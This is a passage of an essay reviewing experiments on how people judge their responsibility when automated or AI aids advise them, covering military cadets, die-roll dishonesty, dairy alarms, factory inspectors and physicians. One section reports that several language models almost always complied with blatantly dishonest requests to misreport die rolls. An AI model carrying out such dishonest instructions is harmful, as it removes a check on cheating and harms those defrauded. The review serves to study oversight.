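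Cadets did this without assistance, with processed information about the enemy and the risk to allies, or with a recommendation. The researchers measured the sense of agency through interval estimates and asked the cadets directly about responsibility. They expected both measures to show less agency as the system did more, as in the autopilot study, and expected the cadets to attack more often.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the group varied the advice itself. Cadets again decided whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block without an AI, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. Some trials were morally hard, and the others had a clear answer. The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the hard trials. The cadets also reported feeling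 less responsible with either AI than without one.

The indirect measure of agency was higher in the morally hard situations, whereas ratings of responsibility were lower when an AI took part. These effects came from different comparisons, unlike those with Bobby, where the presence of a partner appeared to push the two measures in opposite directions. Perhaps the hard trials made cadets attend more closely to what they were doing, while the AI let them share the decision.

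The cadets had some reason to feel less responsible, because the AI influenced their decisions in the hard trials. But they could still choose either action, and no attack happened unless they ordered it.

A later experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on a strike, with and without an AI's recommendation. The recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario and before they chose. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for their decision, from -100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

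The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It also fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds, and the fall was larger in the morally hard trials, from 73.8 to 70.3. These differences are statistically significant but small. Six points is 3% of the full scale, and people who had the AI's advice still rated themselves well towards the "fully responsible" end. Advice seems to reduce felt responsibility much less than removing the choice did in the drone study, though the comparison is rough because that study used a different scale.

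The lower ratings at four seconds are easy to defend, because that leaves little chance to weigh civilian lives against the safety of allied troops and decide well. Even the Patriot operators had ten seconds. The AI's effect on the ratings is harder to justify. The only effect on attack rates that the researchers report is that of the type of trial, although they had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the advice and so decide differently. Participants attacked in 96% of the trials that clearly called for it, 2% of those that clearly did not and 60% of the hard ones.

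Felt responsibility therefore fell without any reported change in how often people attacked. The AI's advice could have led some people to strike and others not to, with the two effects cancelling out in the average. If not, participants rated themselves less responsible because they had received advice, whether or not it made a difference. Of the experiments with an assigned adviser, this one comes closest to showing people deny responsibility they really had, though they denied only a small share of it.

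### Changing people's minds

An adviser can also change what people decide without making them feel any less responsible. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a field study at a US military academy, shows how readily decisions change. As part of a course in military strategy, 62 cadets worked for three months with an assistant that helped with jobs such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21.

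At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians and saving all the soldiers, with about 4 million. They answered once without advice, again after the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after it recommended minimising civilian deaths.

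The first recommendation changed the answers of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human, nearly half of each group. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again after the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original answer. Every cadet who changed their answer after the second recommendation, including some who had ignored the first, moved towards fewer civilian deaths.

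All the cadets heard the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice. Some may have changed their answer because being asked again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. But this would not explain why they moved so consistently in the direction of the advice.

No more than 8% of the cadets' written explanations at either stage amounted to saying that the cadet was just following the assistant. Most cadets appealed to the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or the risks that soldiers accept when they sign up. Several who worked with the robot denied that it had any moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The explanations show that people can take a machine's moral advice without using the machine as an excuse. They do not prove that the cadets' reasons came before their decisions, because people can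 find respectable reasons afterwards.

Other cadets ignored the machine altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian cadets a dozen short video clips in which an unknown person approached friendly troops, carrying a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. The cadets controlled a simulated gun with a mouse and could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

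The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. The authors suggest that the cadets were confident enough in what they could see for themselves not to rely on the labels. They point out that people who expect military AI to reduce mistakes and people who fear it will erode moral restraint both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. If cadets ignore a label, it can hardly make them feel less responsible.

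The Belgian and Australian results are compatible because the two kinds of help were very different. The labels named objects that the cadets could already see, while the Belgian AI gave advice on hard cases with no visible right answer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* also used hard cases. Participants classified ambiguous images as containing enemies or civilians, could reverse their judgement after receiving feedback from an AI agent, and then decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the feedback was random, and the researchers concluded that people trusted it too much. Together, these studies suggest that people rely on a machine mainly when they cannot check its output, but none of them directly varied whether people could check it.

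People sometimes follow a machine's moral advice and still feel entirely in charge. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments, in which people answer after hearing a group unanimously give a different answer. They had 165 people work through 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. The other two groups heard what they believed was an AI but was actually a researcher playing recordings of a synthetic voice. One of these groups heard only the answer, while the other also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the supposed AI gave an answer that went against accepted moral norms.

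The authors report that the AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the human majority did, and that the AI that gave none swayed them less. But their measure of conformity is confusing. They measure the distance between a person's answers and a set of "predicted" answers, and count a small distance as conformity. The predicted answers come from the people who answered alone, so a small distance ought to mean that a person resisted the pressure. The ranking of the groups is therefore less secure than it appears from the statistics.

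A simpler and more persuasive comparison is between the answers participants gave aloud and the ones they wrote down privately. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people were often just going along with the others. The figure was 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't, so people who agreed with the AI apparently believed what they said.

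In interviews afterwards, people who had heard the AI's reasons described it as a guide or a hint, but did not feel they had given up the decision. One said that the authorship was theirs and that they had decided entirely on their own. The researchers use the interviews only as illustrations, so the interviews cannot show how common this feeling was.

These people may have been right about their authorship. Someone who accepts an argument after thinking it over has acted on a reason, and people can change their minds after talking to friends without losing ownership of their views. But the participants could have underestimated the AI's influence. Venerina and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues in which people followed moral advice from ChatGPT while believing that they had decided independently. If the same happened here, the participants' error was the opposite of the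 one in the Belgian time-pressure experiment.

### Lying through a machine

So far, the machine has restricted or advised a person who then makes the final choice. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, instead had people give instructions that a machine carried out. They used a standard test of honesty in which people roll a die and report the number, earning 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two and so on up to 6 cents, so they can earn more by reporting a higher number than they rolled. Earlier research had found that behaviour in this game predicts real dishonesty, such as dodging fares on public transport.

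In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report ten die rolls themselves or to have a machine report them. Each person with a machine was given one of three ways to instruct it.

| Who reports | What the person does | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Reports each roll | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
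| Machine learning from examples | Chooses one of three sets of examples: honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
| Machine pursuing a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The authors explain the pattern by noting that most people want to see themselves as honest, which makes it uncomfortable to cheat knowingly. Someone who tells a machine to report a six after rolling a two cannot avoid knowing that this is a lie. But someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to spell out the lie, and can tell themselves that they only expressed a preference and that the machine worked out the rest.

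The scoring makes the figure for goals look somewhat worse than it is. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, so a person who set it one notch away counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers themselves and when they renamed the ends of the dial.

The authors had not anticipated the fall from 95% to 75% when people had to write explicit rules, and vagueness cannot explain it. People may find it easier to lie when something else delivers the lie. It may also matter that they decided once, in advance, instead of facing the temptation to be honest at each of ten rolls. Only the first explanation makes the machine a moral buffer in Cummings's sense, and the experiment did not separate the two.

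In a second study with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, regardless of how they could instruct it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as those of people whom the researchers had made delegate in the first study. This is evidence that delegation does not merely attract people who already intend to cheat, since the volunteers should then have been less honest.

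The chance to be vague may matter more than the machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the rate with explicit rules. Participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from the machine than from the human, which counts against the idea that people behave worse simply because they are dealing with a computer.

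When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying. The AI models overwhelmingly complied. *Tempted to cheat*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with Zoe Rahwan and Nils Köbis, reports that three of the four models complied with blatantly dishonest requests 98% of the time when the researchers added no safeguards. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so the exact rates may no longer apply. But half of the human agents used what Bandura called the power to refrain, and an organisation that automates a subordinate's job can lose that check on employees who want something dishonest done.

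Rahwan says in the interview that about 75% of people who had tried such tasks with and without this kind of help preferred to do them themselves in future. Köbis mentions follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann, which found that explaining how the system worked did not reduce dishonest use, but that people were less likely to choose a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". This fits the idea that people were relying on deniability, since both settings lead to the same reports but only one is labeled as cheating.

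All these figures measure what people did, so it is only an inference that they also felt less responsible. Tontrup and Sprigman came closer to testing this in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. They gave people $10 to divide between themselves and a stranger. People could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the stranger a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. People who assigned more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it.

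People chose whether to involve the AI, and those with a generous disposition were more likely to do so than selfish people. This makes it less plausible that the gifts were smaller only because selfish people liked using the AI. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people have the most to gain from involving it, because they would feel worse about keeping the money. It is less clear whether people used the AI because they thought it would share the responsibility, or said that it shared the responsibility because they had used it to give less. Either way, they attributed too much responsibility to the AI, because passing on a payment code hardly reduced their control over the money.

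### Giving instructions and checking results

These delegators differ too much from loan officers and drone overseers to serve as evidence about them. A delegator sets the machine's goal before it acts, while an overseer deals with whatever it produces. Delegators also profited from the dishonest result, and they knew what to expect. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. People who know what their instruction will lead to, give it anyway and keep the money have met both the control and epistemic conditions, so if they feel less responsible, they are misjudging their part.

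The loan officer did not choose the software or its target, and he earns nothing extra from a mistaken refusal. He may also have no practical alternative, which may or may not excuse him. The die-roll experiments therefore cannot show whether an officer who does not feel responsible is making the same excuse as the delegators.

The person who delegates at the bank is someone more senior than the officer who signs the letters. A manager who asks developers for software that will "improve the return on lending", and leaves the method to them and the software, has done much the same as a person who turns the dial towards profit. The manager never has to say that creditworthy bakers in one part of town should be refused. If the die-roll results carry over to offices, the bank should check whether the manager is disowning responsibility at least as carefully as it checks the officer.

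## A dairy control room: measuring how much the operator contributes

To tell whether people misjudge their part in a decision, we need to know how large that part was. In the drone study this was easy to establish for the last crash, because nobody could have prevented it. It is harder for the loan officer, who may reject his software's advice but seldom does. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University give a formula for causal responsibility in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They measure it as the share of the result that comes from the person alone. Their main example is an autonomous weapon, but the formula applies to any system in which both a person and a machine influence the result.

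### Contribution as leftover uncertainty

The formula uses entropy, which measures how uncertain something is before anyone observes it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a bank refuses nine applicants in ten, a guess of "refused" will usually be right, and the entropy of its decision is only 0.47 bits. If it refuses everyone, the entropy is zero. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the definition is:

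H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Now suppose an observer learns everything that happened on the automation's side. The observer can usually predict the final action better than before, so the entropy falls. Douer and Meyer attribute whatever uncertainty remains to the person, and define responsibility as the remaining share:

Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally carried out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the measurements the automation takes, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. The slash inside the brackets means "given". The score is 0 if the automation completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of the automation.

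When a machine recommends one of two actions and a person makes the final choice, the formula becomes simpler. With Y as the recommendation and X as the person's choice, it is:

Resp(Z) = H(X/Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the entropy of the recommendation and the choice taken together. The score is the same whether the person must approve each action or only has a chance to veto it, because in the model the person has the same choice either way.

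### Careless disagreement

Suppose the loan software recommends approval half the time, and the officer departs from its advice at random in 5% of cases. He then approves half the applicants too, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can be 95% sure of his decision, which leaves an entropy of −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. His score is therefore 0.29. If he departed at random in only 1% of cases, it would be 0.08. Both scores are much higher than the rates of disagreement because rare, surprising events add a lot to entropy.

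The following table compares him with other invented officers. It assumes that the software is right 95% of the time, whether it recommends approval or refusal.

| What the officer does | Score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0 | 95% |
| Departs at random in 1% of cases | 0.08 | 94.1% |
| Departs at random in 5% of cases | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| Finds and corrects every mistake | 0.29 | 100% |
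| Ignores the software and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 5% |

The officer who corrects every mistake gets the same score as the one who disagrees at random in 5% of cases, although random disagreement nearly doubles the number of errors. The officer who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict his decision. The score therefore measures how independent a person's choices are of the machine, whether or not those choices are good.

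This is less of a problem for the calculations in the original paper. Douer and Meyer assume a rational person who knows how reliable the automation is and departs from its advice only when their own information justifies it, so that person's disagreement reflects judgement. The problem arises when someone calculates the score from what real people did. If a bank rewarded its officers for high scores, for example, it could end up rewarding them for clicking at random.

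### An alert that is almost always right

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the formula to a cheese factory in Israel. An operator and a shift supervisor run its control room, which monitors 30 milk containers. When a sensor signals that a container is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with cleaning fluid. About once a month, an electrical fault in one of the sensors makes a container appear empty when it still holds milk. Flushing it ruins the milk, and about five minutes later the production line usually starts producing green milk products. To check first, the operator has to leave the control room for 15 minutes, climb a ladder and look inside the container.

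Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day on average and gives a false alert about once in 810 working days, so about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that, 90% of the time, they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and an unnecessary inspection costs 750 shekels in lost production.

Even when the operator believes there is milk in the container, the alert is still 99.775% likely to be right, because his memory fails far more often than the sensors do. Inspecting the container would waste about 748 shekels on average, compared with a loss of about 11 from flushing it. Inspecting would be worthwhile only if he were at least 13% sure that the alert was false. The 30 containers produce about 144 alerts a day, so an operator who inspected whenever his memory contradicted an alert would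 make about 14 inspections a day, at a cost of nearly 11,000 shekels. This would prevent one loss a month, of about 5,000 shekels.

The operator's best policy is therefore to obey every alert. If he does, the alert determines his action, so H(X/Y) and his calculated responsibility are both zero.

Even with a score of zero, the operator had control, because he could leave a container alone and find out whether it held milk. Douer and Meyer make a similar distinction when they explain why people may have little influence on a result. Some lack the authority to act, some cannot understand or control an opaque system, and others have full authority but make little difference because of the probabilities involved. The dairy operator is in the last group, because he rarely had a good reason to use his control.

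It is also doubtful that his responsibility for one particular ruined container was zero. Douer and Meyer designed the score for planning systems, so it gives a person's average contribution over many future events. They also describe the counterfactual pivotality model, which applies to a single known event. It scores a person's responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made a difference. If a committee of five votes unanimously, two members would have to change sides before any other member's vote decided the result, so each member scores 1/3. Nothing else had to change for the dairy operator's click to matter, since the milk would have survived if he had checked, so his score would be 1.

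The two scores are compatible because they measure different things. If the operator followed the best policy, replacing him with a wire from the sensor to the flushing system would change nothing on average. On the day of the fault, however, he could have saved the milk, which a wire could not have done. An operator who says he makes no difference to how the place runs may be right, but he would be wrong to say the same about that container.

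### What his colleagues thought

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the dairy: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production-line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. Each person judged whether the operator in the story had acted properly and rated his responsibility for the loss from 0 to 100%.

In one story, the operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and destroyed 2,000 litres of milk, worth 10,000 shekels. The supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier but was away from the control room. The dairy's own operator thought the man in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility, because the alerts were so reliable and so numerous. The other four held him fully responsible. The dairy's supervisor and both managers said he should have consulted his supervisor first.

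This objection exposes a gap in the calculation, which assumes the operator could only flush the container or climb the ladder. A call to the supervisor would have cost far less than 750 shekels. But the operator had no particular reason to call about this alert, and calling about every alert would prevent an average loss of only about 1.3 shekels per call. The objection therefore depends largely on hindsight. A screen showing when someone last filled each container would have helped more than a rule about phoning, and adding one is the dairy's decision, not the operator's.

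In another story, a tired operator obeyed a false alert for a container that he remembered filling hours earlier. The dairy lost 400 litres, worth 2,000 shekels. This time the supervisor and both managers held him only partly responsible, while the production-line worker still held him fully responsible. The loss was smaller and the alert more believable than in the previous story, so it is unclear which made them more lenient. If the question is how well he decided, it makes sense to be more lenient because the alert was believable, but not because the container happened to hold less milk.

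In the remaining story, the operator doubted an alert, climbed up to check and found the container was empty after all. The delay cost 750 shekels. By the calculation, he was the only one of the three operators who chose badly, yet most of the staff thought he had acted correctly. The supervisor, the financial officer and the production-line worker still held him responsible for the delay. The quality manager did not, because she preferred to check whenever there was any doubt.

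Five people, one in each role, cannot show how managers in general think, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. The judges also had interests of their own, since the operator was defending someone in his own job and the supervisor was judging an incident in which a supervisor's absence had contributed to the loss. Still, the answers show how an operator can learn to inspect too often if his colleagues blame him for ruined milk and approve of needless inspections.

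### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

The dairy study did not record how often the operators obeyed the alerts. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared three quantities in two laboratory experiments. Calculated responsibility is the score a perfectly rational person would get. Measured responsibility is the score worked out from a participant's actual choices. The third quantity is how much participants said they felt they had contributed.

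Participants acted as quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped. A simulated aid classed each item as defective or intact, shown by a small square that turned red or green respectively. Participants accepted or rejected the item and immediately saw whether they were right. They gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

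The first experiment had 60 participants, most of them engineering students. The lengths overlapped a great deal for half of them, which made those participants weak inspectors, and much less for the other half. Everyone worked with two aids. The weak aid caught 69% of defects and wrongly flagged 31% of good items, while the strong aid caught 87% and wrongly flagged 13%. Participants made 100 decisions with each aid, the first 50 mainly for practice.

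| Inspector | Aid | Calculated | Measured | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Measured responsibility was fairly close to the calculated value except when weak inspectors worked with the strong aid. Their calculated contribution was 12%, but they contributed 46%. Douer and Meyer found that these inspectors overestimated their own ability and gave the aid too little weight. As a result, they were worse at telling good items from defective ones than the aid was by itself.

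Automation bias would have produced the opposite result. The weak inspectors' high score also shows that careless disagreement is a problem in practice. They contributed more than the best policy required because they used good advice poorly. Someone who saw only the 46% might conclude that their oversight was valuable.

A second experiment, with 30 people, tested whether a person should contribute more when an aid's designers have different priorities from the person using it. All the participants were weak inspectors, and the two aids tested were equally good at telling good items from defective ones. One aid was set to match the participants' priorities. The other was set so strongly to avoid missing defects that it caught 99.6% of them but also flagged 65% of good items, so only about half of the items it flagged were defective.

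The calculated responsibility was 12% with the aid that shared their priorities and 73% with the other aid. The measured values were 43% and 85%, and felt contribution rose from 2.3 to 4.2. Participants therefore recognised that they had more to do when the aid raised so many false alarms. They also repeated the earlier mistake of relying too little on the aid that shared their priorities. A bank might face the same situation if it tuned its loan software to put avoiding defaults above almost everything else. The officer would then have good reason to question a refusal, even if the software estimated risk much better than he did.

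### How accurate the feelings were

Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their own contribution "quite accurately". Average felt contribution did rise and fall with average measured responsibility, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six combinations of inspector and aid in the two experiments. But a correlation shows only that two quantities change together, not that they match. Calculated and measured responsibility had an even higher correlation, 0.98, although weak inspectors contributed almost four times as much as they should have when they had the strong aid.

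To compare the levels, the researchers rescaled the averages for felt contribution and measured responsibility, and found that they were close in the first experiment and identical in the second. The match in the second experiment is weak evidence, because each set had only two averages. Setting the lower of two averages to 0 and the higher to 1 makes any two pairs that rise together match perfectly. Without rescaling, felt contribution was lower on its scale than measured responsibility in every condition, but there is no reason to assume that a rating of 4 out of 7 means 50%. The experiments show that people notice when they contribute more or less, but not whether they judge the amount correctly.

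The ratings also cover only part of what felt responsibility usually means in this subject. Participants rated how much they had used the aid, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. All three ratings concern contribution, and none measures whether participants felt answerable for the defective items they accepted.

Participants also rated the statement "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process." With the strong aid, weak inspectors gave it an average of 4.3, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. For strong inspectors, the averages were 5.0 and 3.9. Participants may have held other people to a higher standard than themselves, or thought that a person can contribute little and still be responsible. Because the statement was about "a human" rather than the participant,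 the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

Douer and Meyer also rescaled these answers and concluded that participants rated another person's responsibility much as they rated their own. But the dairy paper cites the same experiments as evidence that people attribute more responsibility to others than to themselves. The experiments cannot show which conclusion is correct, because the statements about oneself and about others measured different things.

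### The person who acts and the person who watches

Douer and Meyer (2022) examined this difference more directly in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. Participants worked in pairs. One, the actor, made decisions with the help of an automated system while the other watched. They used two systems of different abilities and then gave their views on the system, the actor and the actor's responsibility.

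Actors and observers gave broadly similar assessments, so watching someone else did not by itself produce the large gap found at the dairy. But they explained results differently. Actors tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations, and observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when judging how responsible the actor was.

Both tendencies can distort an inquiry into a mistake. A loan officer may blame the software for a refusal that was partly his own doing, while his manager may forget how good the software usually is and how reasonable it was to follow it. The laboratory observers had watched the actor work, but the dairy's managers had only a description of each incident. People who judge an accident from outside often have only a description too.

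### Judging a single decision afterwards

A bank cannot use an average score to decide whether to discipline someone for one bad decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with a case of this kind. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through unauthorised trading, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and both heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, given that many warning systems produce frequent false alarms.

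For repeated decisions, they apply the original formula to past records. For a single decision, they propose two further measures. One is the person's share in forming the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the probabilities: xₐS uses only the system's information, xₐH uses only the person's, and xₐ combines them in the best way. The share is:

Resp(xₐ) = D(xₐ, xₐS) / [D(xₐ, xₐS) + D(xₐ, xₐH)]

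D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The share is 0 if the combined estimate equals the system's, meaning the person added nothing, and 1 if it equals the person's own estimate.

The other measure is how reasonable the chosen action was, given the information the person had. U is the expected value of an action, xₛ is the action chosen and xₛ* is the best one available:

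Rsnble(xₛ) = exp[U(xₛ/xₐ)] / exp[U(xₛ*/xₐ)]

The best action scores 1, and an action with a much lower expected value scores close to 0.

The numerical example is abstract, but it fits a bank employee who receives a fraud alert. One case in five is fraudulent. The alert alone makes fraud 72% likely, while the employee's own evidence alone would make it only 1% likely. Combining the two gives 8%, and the employee's share in forming this estimate is 79%. With the payoffs in the example, dismissing the alert has an expected value of 7.6 and acting on it −8.4, so dismissing it is fully reasonable. The transaction nevertheless turns out to be fraudulent, as will happen in 8% of such cases.

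The employee therefore supplied most of the information behind a decision that turned out to be wrong, but still decided reasonably. This measure improves on the original score, which could not distinguish good disagreement from bad. The dairy operator who obeyed the false alert would also be rated fully reasonable, contrary to his managers' verdict.

However, the measure is based only on the information the person has. A loan officer who never opens the file has only the software's recommendation, and following it may be reasonable on that evidence. He would then score 1 even if he had plenty of time to read the file and it plainly showed that the baker could repay. The epistemic condition also covers what a person should have known, which the formula leaves out.

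The score also depends on the unit used for costs. For the dairy operator who doubted the alert, checking was on average about 737 shekels worse than flushing. The reasonableness of checking is practically zero if costs are measured in shekels, but about 0.48 if they are measured in thousands of shekels. Douer and Meyer find that most actions come out as either fully reasonable or not at all, but that pattern depends on the size of the numbers. An inquiry could safely use the measure to identify the best action, but should be wary of using it to decide how bad the others were.

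### When the feeling fits the contribution

The laboratory inspectors had unusually good conditions for judging their own contribution. They made many similar decisions, learned immediately whether each was correct and could compare two aids. Even so, in Douer and Meyer's statistical analysis, the inspectors' opinion of the aid's ability explained more of how much they felt they had contributed than their actual contribution did. The researchers did not vary that opinion independently, so the analysis cannot prove that it caused the feeling. A causal link is plausible, though, because people can form an impression of how good a machine is more easily than they can work out how often they changed its decisions.

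If this is right, people will judge their own contribution accurately as long as they have a fair idea of the machine's ability and rely on it accordingly. A good reputation can mislead them, as it did the captains who deferred to the *Vincennes*. So can a lack of feedback, as it did the drone overseers who accepted responsibility for an unavoidable crash. The loan officer rarely finds out whether a refusal was a mistake, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so he may spend years misjudging how much he adds.

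Douer and Meyer suggest showing operators and their managers how well the system and the person perform, along with the person's responsibility score. This would probably help managers like those at the dairy, who might be slower to blame an operator if they knew that 3,999 alerts in 4,000 were genuine. The effect on the operator could be worse. Douer and Meyer warn that people who correctly feel they have little influence may interfere more than necessary to be involved, or may lose the motivation to act when they should. An operator who learns that his score is zero understands his average contribution correctly, but has less reason to pay attention on the one day a month when a sensor fails.

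## Overriding wrong outputs: physicians, insurance reviewers and child-welfare screeners

The dairy operator could settle any doubt about a sensor by climbing a ladder and looking, but most overseers have no check that certain. Physicians, insurance staff and child-welfare workers have all had to override computer systems that were wrong, or that they believed were wrong, and they faced different obstacles.

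### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice a medical AI failing. The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it became less accurate over four blocks of ten recordings, each with five normal and five abnormal.

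| Block | Correct recommendations | Normal hearts called abnormal | Abnormal hearts called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the third block, the AI called three of the five normal hearts abnormal, and three of the five abnormal ones too, so its advice did not help distinguish between them. In the last block it was always wrong, so a physician who realised this could have classified every recording correctly by choosing the opposite answer.

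Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, participants overrode 58% of its recommendations and accepted 42%. A 2004 mammogram study, cited by Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), produced similar figures, with experienced physicians failing to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

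Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could change it after seeing the recommendation. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from anchoring on the AI's answer. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The researchers had expected cognitive forcing to help participants catch errors.

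The results suggest that making people commit to an answer first did not protect them from bad advice, but do not establish that judging first is harmful. The two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = .037), but individual scores varied widely, and a simple comparison of the averages in the last block gives a p-value of about .09. Across the whole experiment, the groups performed almost equally well.

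One group judged the recordings before seeing the AI's advice, and their first answers show what participants could do without help. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly during the experiment, but from the second block on, participants did worse with the AI than this baseline. In the last block, the AI's advice could only draw people away from correct answers, so many of those who ended up wrong must have classified the heart correctly and then changed their minds, although they were completely free to reject the advice.

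The last block had another fault besides the wrong recommendations. Each recording came with two visual displays of the sound, and the researchers deliberately took the sound and the displays from different recordings, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong advice. However, the mismatch probably did not cause most of the drop in accuracy, because participants who gave a judgement before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate in that first judgement as before, despite the mismatched material.

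### Why so few noticed

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned on their own that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. Some of those 18 may have realised it only when asked, since the question itself suggests a change.

A decline in an AI's accuracy can be hard for a physician to see. Suppose she is right 80% of the time without help, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with the AI in about 2.6 of the first ten cases, 4.4 of the next ten, 5 of the third ten and 8 of the last ten. The rise from two or three disagreements to four or five could easily be chance. Eight should make her suspicious, but the disagreements alone do not show whether she or the AI is at fault. If she has heard that the AI is 96% accurate, the obvious conclusion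 is that she is making more mistakes than usual.

The participants' ratings partly fit this account. Those who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues note that this confidence had fallen by the third block, while trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. They tentatively suggest that physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. However, participants rated their confidence after every recording and their trust only after every fifth, so a fall in trust was harder to detect. Over the experiment, both ratings fell by about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

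The physicians received no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to correct their overreliance on the aid. The factory inspectors in Douer and Meyer's experiments received this feedback after every item, and they relied too little on a good aid. The studies differed in many other ways, so the lack of feedback may not explain why the physicians relied too much on theirs.

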